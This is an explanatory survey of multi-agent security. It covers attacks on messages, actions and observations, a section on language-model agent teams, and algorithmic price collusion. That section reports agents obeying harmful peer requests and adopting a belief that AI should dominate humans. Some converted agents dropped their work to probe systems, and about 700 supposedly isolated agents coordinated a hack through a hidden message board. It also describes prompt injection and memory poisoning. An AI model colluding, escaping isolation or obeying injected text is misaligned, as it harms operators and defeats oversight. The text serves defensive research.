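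The designer must choose how many bad teammates to prepare for. M3DDPG, an early method, trains each agent as if all the others might change their actions slightly in the most harmful direction. Li, Guo and colleagues argue in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) that this makes agents too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control all their teammates. An agent that never trusts its teammates also loses the benefit of working with them.

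Suppose car 2 can either rely on car 1 or guard against it. Relying earns 10 points if car 1 is honest and loses 20 if it is compromised. Guarding earns 4 points either way. A car trained only for the worst case always guards, so it scores 6 points less than it could have on every approach with an honest partner. A car that knows only that 10% of partners are compromised expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points from relying, so it always relies, even when its partner has been driving suspiciously all day.

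### Treating honesty as unknown

Li and colleagues, who also developed the attack that lured a small robot away from its group, let agents revise their trust over time. They model the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's types. At the start of each episode, each agent i receives a type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if it is Byzantine. An attacker replaces a Byzantine agent's actions with any others. The types stay fixed during the episode, the attacker knows them, and at most one agent is Byzantine.

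Methods that use only the prior probabilities p(θ) look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of Σ p(θ) × min V(θ)

where V(θ) is the team's expected return for those types and the minimum is over the attacker's policies. Li and colleagues replace p(θ) with p(θ | h), the probability given everything the agent has observed so far. Each agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule and acts on the result.

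In the example, relying on car 1 is worthwhile as long as the probability that it is compromised stays below 20%. Suppose an honest car brakes hard on 10% of steps and a compromised one on 20%, so each time car 1 brakes hard, the odds that it is compromised double. The odds start at 1:9, a probability of 10%. After one hard stop they are 2:9, or 18%, and car 2 still relies on car 1. After a second in a row they are 4:9, or 31%, and car 2 starts to guard. If car 1 then drives normally for long enough, car 2 will trust it again.

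Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under standard conditions, although the agents may need to act at random to reach it. They also prove that, in the limit of infinite time, using updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as using the prior alone. They argue that the beliefs converge to the truth, which requires that teammates can observe a difference between the compromised agent's behaviour and an honest agent's. If car 1 imitates an honest car until it attacks, car 2's belief stays near the prior and the method loses its advantage. Sun and Wang's example of an attacker that holds back raises the same difficulty. A long-run guarantee also offers little protection if the first false stop causes a crash.

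Li and colleagues report that their agents outperformed earlier methods by large margins in a simple matrix game, a foraging task and *StarCraft II*. The agents also coped better with teammates that acted at random and with attacks on their observations. They can become more or less trusting during an episode, but their policies stay fixed after training, so they can't learn a new response to an attacker they were never prepared for.

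### Certifying decisions against small changes

Certified defences for messages have a partial counterpart that protects what an agent observes. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to an agent's observation many times and record which action the policy chooses each time. The agent takes the most frequent action. If that action has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the choice can't change as long as the observation changes by less than

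d = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose car 2 measures car 1's position and σ is half a metre. If 90% of the noisy readings lead to braking and 10% to accelerating, car 2's decision is safe against any change of less than 0.64 metres. If the split is 60 to 40, the limit is only 0.13 metres.

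Each probability is an estimate from a finite sample, so each certificate can be wrong. With a 0.1% chance of error per certificate, a team of ten has up to a 1% chance of at least one error at each step. Mu and colleagues control these errors with a statistical correction that accounts for how much each agent matters to the team's reward. They then search possible sequences of actions for a lower limit on the team's total reward. Their guarantees for teams of two and four agents were meaningful and tighter than those from earlier methods.

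The certificate covers changes to what an agent observes, such as tampering with a camera, but not most hostile actions by a teammate. A false stop can leave car 1 many metres from where it would otherwise be, far beyond the limit, and car 2's camera shows the new position correctly. Keeping the same decision could also be dangerous, because car 2 may need to brake to avoid hitting car 1. Mu and colleagues note that teams trained to expect good decisions from every member do not reliably predict their reward when some behave badly.

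AME can tolerate completely false messages because car 2 can decide without them, but car 2 can't ignore a stopped car. The nearest equivalent for actions is a task with spare capacity, which the remaining agents can finish even if one agent acts as harmfully as it can.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The attacker doesn't have the sender's key | Receivers can detect altered or forged messages, but not lies | Key management and some computing |
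| Message filter | Labelled examples of attacks; altered messages that still contain traces of the originals | Nothing; an adapting attacker still took 20–30% of the return | May damage honest messages |
| R-MACRL | Enough training to find the important attacks | An approximate equilibrium among the policies found | Repeated training; up to 2.5 points of win rate without an attack in Ma and colleagues' T2MAC tests |
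| Training against varied attackers | Limited changes to each message | Nothing | Training many attackers |
| AME | Fewer than half of the messages are false, and the honest ones largely agree | The action matches, or lies within the range of, what honest messages suggest | Many runs per decision; can suppress a lone true warning |
| Active defence | The receiver can check messages against its own knowledge | Less weight on a message means less influence for the action it favours | An extra network and labelled training data |
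| DMAC | Several agents have useful information | Nothing | Retraining; up to 9% more communication in the cases above |
| Penalty on power | A good solution exists that depends less on others | Nothing | Some normal performance |
| Removing a detected agent | The detector and the search for the source are right | No further harm from that agent if it can be physically stopped | A lost member, sometimes an honest one; earlier damage remains |
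| Training for worst-case teammates | The training attacks resemble the real ones | Nothing against other attacks | Excessive caution with honest teammates |
| Byzantine Bayesian game | One attacker per episode, whose behaviour reveals its type | In the long run, at least as good as relying on the prior | Training against a worst-case attacker; slow reactions when evidence is weak |
| Certified smoothing | Small changes to observations | The action stays the same, with high probability | Many runs per decision; little protection against hostile actions |

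## Language-model agents that exchange text, files and tool actions

The defences described so far protect agents that learned to work together through reward. Agents built on language models can already read and write when they join a team, because their models learned to continue text by training on a huge collection of it. They can therefore understand a new teammate or an attacker without any joint training.

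### How a team exchanges information

A language model only produces text, so a program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a context containing its instructions, its task and the results of earlier steps, and replies with the next operation, such as reading a file. The program carries out the operation, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In Dec-POMDP terms, each result is an observation, and the context is the part of the history the agent still has. Before the context is cleared, the agent must save anything it will need later in a memory, which is often an ordinary text file.

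In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues built a team of six coding agents that share one computer and one queue of tasks. The agents can edit files, run commands and send one another private messages. The agents in *Instant Software Factories* (2026) have no private messages. They run on a schedule and remember only what is on a shared board. Some report faults there, others propose changes to the code, and separate agents decide which changes to accept.

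Suppose one agent, the coder, changes the braking software for the cars at the junction, and another, the tester, checks it. The coder can send the tester a message, edit a file that the tester will read, or use a tool to install the new version in the cars. The message is explicit communication by any of the earlier criteria. Editing the file to fix a fault is close to stigmergy, or coordination through traces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples of stigmergy.

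One file can contain both explicit and implicit signals. If the coder replaces one comment in the program with another, the software runs as before and only readers notice, so by the swap test the comment works like a message. Replacing a line of code, however, changes how the cars brake. The criterion based on physical position cannot be applied here because the agents have no bodies.

| What the coder does | Separate channel | Coder's intent | Does the choice of text change more than what others observe? |
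|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the tester a message | Explicit | Explicit | No |
| Writes a comment for the tester in the program | Implicit | Explicit | No |
| Saves a note for itself in a shared folder | Implicit | Implicit | No |
| Corrects a line of code | Implicit | Implicit | Yes: the program behaves differently |
| Installs the program in the cars | Implicit | Implicit | Yes: the cars behave differently |

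### Text that acts as a command

Text can express more than the lists of numbers that the earlier agents exchanged, including facts ("there is a pedestrian") and orders ("accelerate"). The operator's instructions, a teammate's message and the contents of a file all reach the model as text in one context, and the model has to determine which to follow. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that the agent is supposed to treat as data.

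Reading a file can have the same effect on an agent as receiving a command. So can retrieving entries from its own memory. *SMSR* (2026) points out that these entries work as examples that shape the agent's later behaviour. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that a teammate's message should remain a bounded contribution and not become an unverified control signal.

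As in reinforcement learning, hostile text does harm only if the agent that receives it acts on it, whether it arrives as a message, a comment or a memory entry. A hostile tool call can do harm directly, as hostile braking can, even if no other agent responds to it.

### Harmful messages between agents

Agents may be less careful with requests from agents they work with than with requests from strangers. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful operation when another agent requested it. The experiment used none of the usual tricks for bypassing refusals, so it isolated the effect of trust between agents.

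Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a harmful idea could spread through a team of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and the aim of passing it on, and allowed it only to send private messages. Each agent then ran for 30 turns. Another language model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as converted only if its file openly advocated the belief.

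The harmful belief, that AI systems should dominate humans, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, converted agents abandoned their coding task and began probing the computer system they were working on. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Converted agents also wrote the belief into files, where it could remain after their contexts were cleared.

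Adoption was much lower when the compromised agent could reach only one teammate, which in turn could reach the others, because the idea often did not spread past that teammate.

These findings are compatible with those of *The Dark Side of LLMs*, because the two experiments measured different things. An agent can carry out one harmful request without adopting a belief or recording anything in its memory. The memory score can also miss agents that did adopt a belief. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, wrote nothing to memory in one of the tests, apparently because it handled the tool poorly.

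### A shared store nobody announced

Agents can also exchange information without knowing that they have teammates. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a place to save intermediate results. The instructions described this store as the agent's own and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

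Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither knew the other's number. Each saved its own sum, 34 or 39, in the store under the name used in its task. Both later looked at the store again, found the other agent's sum and reported 1326.

The researchers then made each agent's store private and changed nothing else. Before this change, with GPT-6 Astra, both agents found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. With private stores, they succeeded in none. The agents still saved their results in every run, but neither could read the other's.

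In a further test, the instructions omitted the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents had looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and without the clause almost none looked again.

One agent in the example run also read a wrong value. It found 77, which another agent had saved under the same name, and rejected it because it had already worked out that its own answer was 52. The two agents that needed each other's sums could not check the values they read this way.

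The store in this experiment caused no harm, but agents used a similar one in an attack in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Abrahamsson and colleagues explain that the board was part of a shared cache for software packages. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

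### Contaminated memories and files

An attacker who plants false or hostile text in an agent's memory may not need to act again. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, whereas an agent without a memory might leak only one.

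Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The agent begins each task with a fresh context plus whatever it retrieves from memory, so memory links one session to the next much as a shared store links two agents. The attacker adds text to a single tool result in one session and does nothing else. The benchmark records whether the text enters memory, whether the agent later retrieves it, and whether the agent then does what the attacker wanted.

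It measures the damage in two ways. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the attacker succeeds at least once after the contaminated session. Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which the attacker succeeds. Suppose three sequences each have ten later sessions, and the attacker succeeds in five, one and none of them. The behavioural reach is 2/3, and the task-level reach is 6/30, or 20%.

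All five memory systems in the benchmark were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Some kept the original entry for a long time. In others, the contamination spread as the agent acted on the entry and saved a record of its actions. Attackers who adapted the text to the memory system increased their success by about 2% to 31%.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that contamination spreads more readily through shared memories, so separate memories give some protection. But *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that contamination can also spread between personal assistants that have private memories and cannot contact one another, because their users exchange ordinary files. An assistant reads a contaminated report, stores part of it, and later reproduces that part in a document that another user's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, contamination from a single file reached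 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops.

The main version of this attack worked only if the assistants could reach an outside server. Without one, each assistant had to reproduce the harmful text from memory, and the text weakened each time it was passed on because assistants summarized it or left parts out.

### Checking messages

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between language-model agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, and that agents often identify one another only by role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate. Signatures would stop such impersonation, but a compromised agent could still sign and send false messages.

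A filter can examine a message's contents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Abdelnabi and colleagues for travel-planning agents. One layer converts incoming free text into a fixed format, which leaves little room for a hidden command. A second withholds private data that the task doesn't require, and a third checks every action the agent proposes. Together, the layers reduced leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and successful calendar-deletion attacks from 45% to zero.

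Agents can also learn from examples what to refuse. In an experiment by Peigné and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe, seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory and one compromised agent tried to cause an explosion. The researchers gave the agents false memories of having safely handled a malicious request:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless but unusual requests accepted |
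|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning teammates | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The stronger version prevented more than half of the explosions without making the agents less cooperative. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Such a warning is less likely to help against a false technical claim that looks like ordinary work.

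### Why unusual behaviour is hard to define

The normality scores that Kazari and colleagues used worked best in *StarCraft II*, where units choose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent's action is a piece of text, and many texts may be equally good. The same operation can also be right or wrong depending on the reason for it. For example, a coder may delete a test because it is out of date or to hide a fault.

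Normal behaviour also varies with the model and its instructions. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in every run, while agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Removing one clause from the instructions then cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 100% to 2%. A detector trained before that change would have flagged the honest agents' new behaviour as highly abnormal.

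Accidents can look like coordination, too. In 17 of the 50 runs in one set with GPT-5 nano, agents read one another's entries, mostly because two of them had picked the same name, such as "calc", and one had overwritten the other's value. A monitor that treated every such read as a secret exchange would have raised many false alarms.

Xue and colleagues' claim that attacks through actions are easy to detect is much less plausible for a team of coding agents than for a team of simulated soldiers. An attacker can plant text in a shared file without doing anything unusual, because the agents routinely read and write files.

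### Detection from internal activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, avoid having to define normal text by looking inside the model. Their detector, AcMAS, uses activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output:

1. When an agent finishes a reply, AcMAS takes the list of activations h from the model's last layer.
2. It scales each such list from known honest runs to length 1 and averages them into a prototype μ.
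3. It measures how far the direction of a new list departs from the prototype: δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).
4. It flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, 0.12 in the experiments.

AcMAS doesn't need to know how the harmful text arrived. The tests covered hostile prompts, false tool results and contaminated memories, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. Xu and colleagues compared it with two detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, that represent the team as a network of agents and messages and look for suspicious patterns. These are the averages over five test sets, with all agents running the open model gpt-oss-20b:

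| Detector | Agents act in | F1 | AUC | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Rounds | 0.94 | 0.99 | 5% |
| AcMAS | Their own time | 0.93 | 0.98 | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 0.71 | 0.92 | 23% |
| G-Safeguard | Their own time | 0.43 | 0.65 | 48% |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 0.56 | 0.80 | 33% |
| BlindGuard | Their own time | 0.33 | 0.52 | 55% |

The older detectors rely on agents exchanging messages in regular rounds, and they performed much worse when each agent acted as soon as it had work. AcMAS evaluates each agent separately, so timing had little effect on its performance.

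Xu and colleagues also try to repair a flagged agent rather than remove it. They move its activations towards the prototype and have the model write its reply again:

h′ = h + λ (μ − h)

The strength λ grows from 0 at the threshold to 1 when δ reaches 0.35, so an agent with δ = 0.235 moves halfway. Without a defence, 88% of attacks succeeded. Repair reduced this to 3%, and teams completed 98% of their tasks. With G-Safeguard, which isolates the agents it flags, 13% of attacks succeeded and teams completed 83% of their tasks. A task counted as complete if the team produced any final answer, even an incorrect one.

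If one reply in 1,000 comes from a compromised agent, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for each real one. These errors do less harm with repair than with removal, because an honest agent just over the threshold gets only a slight correction.

The method also needs access to the model's activations, which outside users of a commercial model normally don't have. The method is less accurate on new kinds of task until someone supplies 50 to 100 honest examples. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could evade it by shifting an agent's activations gradually.

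### Limits built into the environment

Agents can also hide coordination inside ordinary-looking text, where a monitor that reads every message may miss it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue from cases like this that detection can't be the only defence. Some attacks may leave records that look just like those of honest work. A standard result in statistics shows what follows. If P is the probability distribution of the records that honest agents leave and Q that of the records under attack, every detector satisfies

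share of attacks caught − share of honest runs flagged ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of records. If the two distributions are identical, the distance is zero, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks must also flag 90% of honest runs. Sun and Wang's controller had a similar problem with an attacker that held back.

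Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore want the environment itself to limit harm by restricting protocols, permissions, resources and shared state. If the coder's tool can install new braking software in only one test car a day, a bad version can reach at most one car a day, even if no one suspects the coder. They present these restrictions as a complement to monitoring and leave the formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work.

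CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, shows how permissions can work. One language model turns the user's request into a plan without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. An instruction hidden in a document can still corrupt a value, but the rules can block a tool call that uses it. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, and completed about as many tasks as without the defense. It has trouble when the next step depends on what a document contains, and researchers have yet to extend this kind of protection to whole teams of agents.

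The private stores in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues were another such limit. They closed the channel completely, but honest agents could no longer use it either and had no joint successes. The researchers recommend separating shared state where possible, giving each agent its own set of names, and keeping logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers often neglect this separation for convenience.

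A limit covers only the routes its designers thought of, and in the July incident nobody had considered that agents could communicate through the package cache. Permissions for single operations can also allow harmful combinations. An agent may have good reason to read a customer file and to send an email, but sending the email after reading the file can leak the file's contents.

Unlike cars, software teams can hold back a change to a program until somebody has checked it. The agents in *Instant Software Factories* work this way, so a faulty line of code has to pass review before it becomes part of the product. But review comes too late for an operation that takes effect immediately, such as sending a password to an outside server.

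## Why security work on communication concentrates on messages

Xue and colleagues cite the conspicuousness of hostile actions as a reason for studying messages, but it can't be the whole reason, because in some tasks hostile actions do serious damage and are hard to detect. Researchers also have practical reasons, some better than others. The concentration on messages is limited to research that calls its subject communication, and messages are a minor topic in research on attacks against learning agents as a whole.

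### What researchers attack

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on agents that have finished training. They collected 350 papers, mostly from leading conferences. Of these, 85 met their criteria, which included testing an attack or a defence in experiments, and the final set contained 57. They sort attacks by how the attacker reaches the agent:

| What the attacker does | At the junction | What the survey found |
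|---|---|---|
| Alters what an agent observes | Tampers with car 2's camera | 32 attacks, nearly all on single agents |
| Alters an agent's action | Overrides car 1's brakes | 5 papers, all on single agents |
| Acts in the shared environment | Drives car 1 so that car 2 makes a mistake | 6 papers |
| Alters a message | Changes car 1's warning on the way | 2 papers |
| Sends a new false message | Radios a warning that no honest car sent | 2 papers |

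The survey covers work up to about 2022. Only one of the two papers on altered messages, by Xue and colleagues, concerns a MARL team; the other, by Tu and colleagues, doesn't involve reinforcement learning. More have followed, but Standen and colleagues still describe such attacks as relatively few in *Finding the Weakest Link* and cite four earlier ones.

Attacks on observations and actions have spread from single agents to teams. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on actions as widely studied. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams that control robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. Of the 13 kinds of disturbance it tests, six affect observations,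 six affect actions, one affects the environment and none affects messages.

Part of the apparent focus on messages comes from labelling. The survey classifies tampering with what car 2 sees of car 1 as an attack on observations, and false braking by car 1 as a "natural adversarial example". Neither counts as an attack on communication, although both exploit what car 2 learns by watching car 1. If all six papers on hostile behaviour counted as attacks through implicit communication, they would outnumber the four on messages, but counting all six would be too generous because some of the damage may have been direct.

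Lee and colleagues' own attack shows how the label can hide the subject. They split a team into two groups and measure how much the second influences the first:

I(o₁′, a₁ ; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′ ; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁ ; a₂ | τ)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the groups' actions, o₁′ is what the first group observes next, τ is the history, and I is mutual information. The first term on the right measures how much the second group's actions affect what the first group observes, which is in effect implicit communication, though it isn't called that. The attack reduces this term by setting the most informative entries in the first group's observations to zero. In a *StarCraft II* battle with one soldier in the first group and seven in the second, it selected the entries that showed the other seven. The attack also changes actions to reduce the second term, so that the groups' choices are no longer coordinated.

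Lee and colleagues call all this "interaction" and list attacks on communication separately. Their observation attack blocks true information but doesn't plant false information. Many researchers now study attacks on actions, but few ask what a hostile action leads teammates to believe.

### Changing a message and nothing else

An experimenter can alter an agent's messages without changing its action policy, as Xue and colleagues did. Any fall in the team return must then come from how the agents responded to the messages. Making the agent's actions hostile and leaving the messages alone is just as easy to set up, but the results are harder to interpret because the actions also lower the return directly.

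This is a good reason for designing an experiment that way, but it doesn't make the attack realistic. An interceptor who can reach only the radio can't control car 1's driving, but an attacker who has taken over the whole car may prefer to use the brakes as well.

Normal driving can even work against the attacker, because it still conveys the truth. Suppose car 1 brakes for a pedestrian while the attacker makes it radio "clear". With the earlier figures for the busier junction, the braking alone raises car 2's belief in a pedestrian to 69%, or odds of 9:4. Suppose also that honest cars radio "clear" on 1% of approaches with a pedestrian and on 99% of those without, whether or not they brake. The message then changes the odds to

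(9 × 0.01) : (4 × 0.99) ≈ 1 : 44

which is a probability of about 2%. Car 2 drives on, because it learned from honest teammates that the radio is more reliable than the brakes. The combination wouldn't look suspicious either, since honest cars brake without a pedestrian on 8% of all approaches. Here the attack succeeds in spite of the honest braking, but if the radio had been less reliable in training, the braking would have counted for more.

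### Getting in through the network

Messages often travel over a network, where an outsider may be able to intercept and change them. Standen and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than altering what an agent observes, which requires access to its sensors or surroundings. An altered message also appears to come from a trusted sender. Because people often can't read learned messages, the attacker may not need to keep the changes small.

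However, access doesn't explain the research very well. Xue and colleagues, Blumenkamp and Prorok, and Tu and colleagues all studied hostile senders inside the team, who don't need to break into a network. When messages are authenticated, the main threat is an attacker who controls an agent, and that attacker can usually control the agent's actions as well as its messages.

Acting in the environment may be the easiest route for an attacker. An attacker can drive its own car on a public road, or join a computing cluster as an ordinary worker, as Li and colleagues point out. In their survey, Standen and colleagues agree that this route is the most feasible, but judge it the most difficult to exploit and the least effective. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the attacks on Go programs, in which an attacker limited to legal moves won most of its games. Standen and colleagues didn't base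 their judgement on a comparison of the routes, and they recommend that researchers make one.

### Defining and measuring an attack

A separate set of messages makes it easy to state what the attacker may do. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues use three quantities to describe how detectable an attack is: how far each message changes, how many messages change at a time, and how often the attacker interferes. An experimenter can vary one and hold the others fixed.

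Researchers can define attacks on observations and actions just as precisely as attacks on messages. The 2023 survey proposes a model of attacks on actions, with limits on the attacks' size and timing. Zhu and colleagues search for the most harmful joint action, then adjust the compromised agents' observations, within a fixed limit, until their policies choose actions close to it. Lee and colleagues prove that a team under their combined attack is equivalent to a team in another Dec-POMDP whose transitions, observations and rewards include the attack's effects, so standard training methods still apply.

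A limit on messages does have one advantage. If a message arrives as sent and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.1, the receiver's input changes by at most 0.1. A limit on actions gives no such assurance, because the effects build up. If car 1 brakes harder than usual by 0.5 metres per second squared for four seconds, it ends up

½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4 metres

behind where it would have been, and car 2 sees the whole difference.

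Damage from attacks on actions is also harder to measure. Standen and colleagues argue in the survey that rewards and win rates don't easily reveal which weakness such an attack has exploited. They suggest using regret, the gap between the action an agent took and the best one in hindsight. Regret at the moment of the attack shows how harmful the forced action was, and regret in the following steps shows how badly the agent copes with the resulting situation. For car 2, the regret after a false stop would separate its own mistakes from the delay that car 1 caused.

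### Defences with proofs

Work on messages can also produce guarantees. AME, for example, has one that holds when fewer than half of the messages are false. Such guarantees may help keep researchers interested, but they can't explain how the focus on messages began, because the first studies of message attacks came before AME. Guarantees aren't unique to messages either, since certified smoothing provably protects decisions against small changes in observations.

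The survey shows a different imbalance in defences. Standen and colleagues found only one paper that defended against altered actions, three that defended against false messages, and six that defended against hostile behaviour in the environment, mostly by training the agent against an opponent. Researchers had therefore worked on defences against hostile behaviour, but these defences could not simply discard what the hostile agent sent.

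### What a message-only threat model leaves out

Li and colleagues, who lured a robot away from its group, object that message attacks don't apply to agents that send no messages, and many mainstream cooperative algorithms produce such agents. A compromised member of such a team can still mislead its teammates through its actions.

Even for teams that do use messages, the choice of threat model limits what a result can establish. An attacker who controls both messages and actions can do at least as much damage as one who controls only messages:

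lowest return under both ≤ lowest return under messages alone

A successful message attack therefore proves that the team is also vulnerable to a fully compromised agent. A successful defence against message attacks doesn't prove that the team is safe from such an agent, which may still be able to do all the damage through its actions. The 2023 survey suggests that combining both kinds of attack could be much more effective than using either alone, but it found no examples of a combined attack.

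Later experiments by Li and colleagues also give reason to doubt that protection against one kind of disturbance carries over to another. They found that a team that could handle disturbed actions by all its members might still fail when a single member's observations were disturbed. They didn't test messages, so this is only indirect evidence that a team trained to resist false messages may be unprepared for false stops.

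They also distinguish robustness (performing well during a disturbance) from resilience (recovering afterwards). To measure resilience, they start the team in a disturbed state and let it continue without further interference. Some policies were robust but not resilient, often because their training had rarely included such states. A study of hostile actions needs both measures, since a car that has stopped across the junction still blocks it after the attacker has gone.

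### Prices as signals

Xue and colleagues left out actions because they expected hostile ones to stand out. Competition law also concentrates on explicit exchanges, but it does so because tacit coordination is hard to tell from ordinary business. If the managers of two petrol stations agree on a price by phone, they generally break the law. If each only watches the other's sign and neither undercuts, prices may end up just as high, but competition authorities struggle to show coordination because the stations may charge the same simply because they pay the same for fuel.

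In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that learning programs can coordinate without messages. They let Q-learning programs compete repeatedly on price in a simulated market, and the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program undercut the other, a period of low prices followed as punishment, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The results held when firms had different costs or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

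This is coordination against customers, not an attack on an agent, since neither program deceives the other and both earn more. Still, any coordination works through implicit communication, because each price is an ordinary action that the other program observes.

A small invented example shows how punishment can keep prices high. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, then 5 in each of three periods of punishment, before profits return to 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, it gains 5 and loses

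5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 13.5

so undercutting doesn't pay.

Later work has confirmed the high prices but cast doubt on this explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment with two firms and reports that undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had argued. But the best possible deviation, calculated against a partner whose strategy stayed fixed, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they never tried this deviation. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%, so each program had learned habits that worked only with its own partner.

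Results for newer algorithms are more mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that programs that can set any price could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. Where punishments didn't support the high prices, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These results don't directly contradict the 17.5%, because the algorithms differ and Frick's 36% is for one-period deviations.

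The question matters in practice. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of companies offering repricing software say their algorithms teach themselves. Researchers have also begun to study language models that set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues placed such agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues studied and examined whether the agents reason about the risk of a price war.

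Prices can rise above the competitive level even when the programs don't threaten or punish each other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this happening with much simpler methods, which estimate demand with a flawed model and then choose the best price under it. An investigator who saw only the high prices couldn't tell whether the programs had learned to respond to each other or had each misestimated demand.
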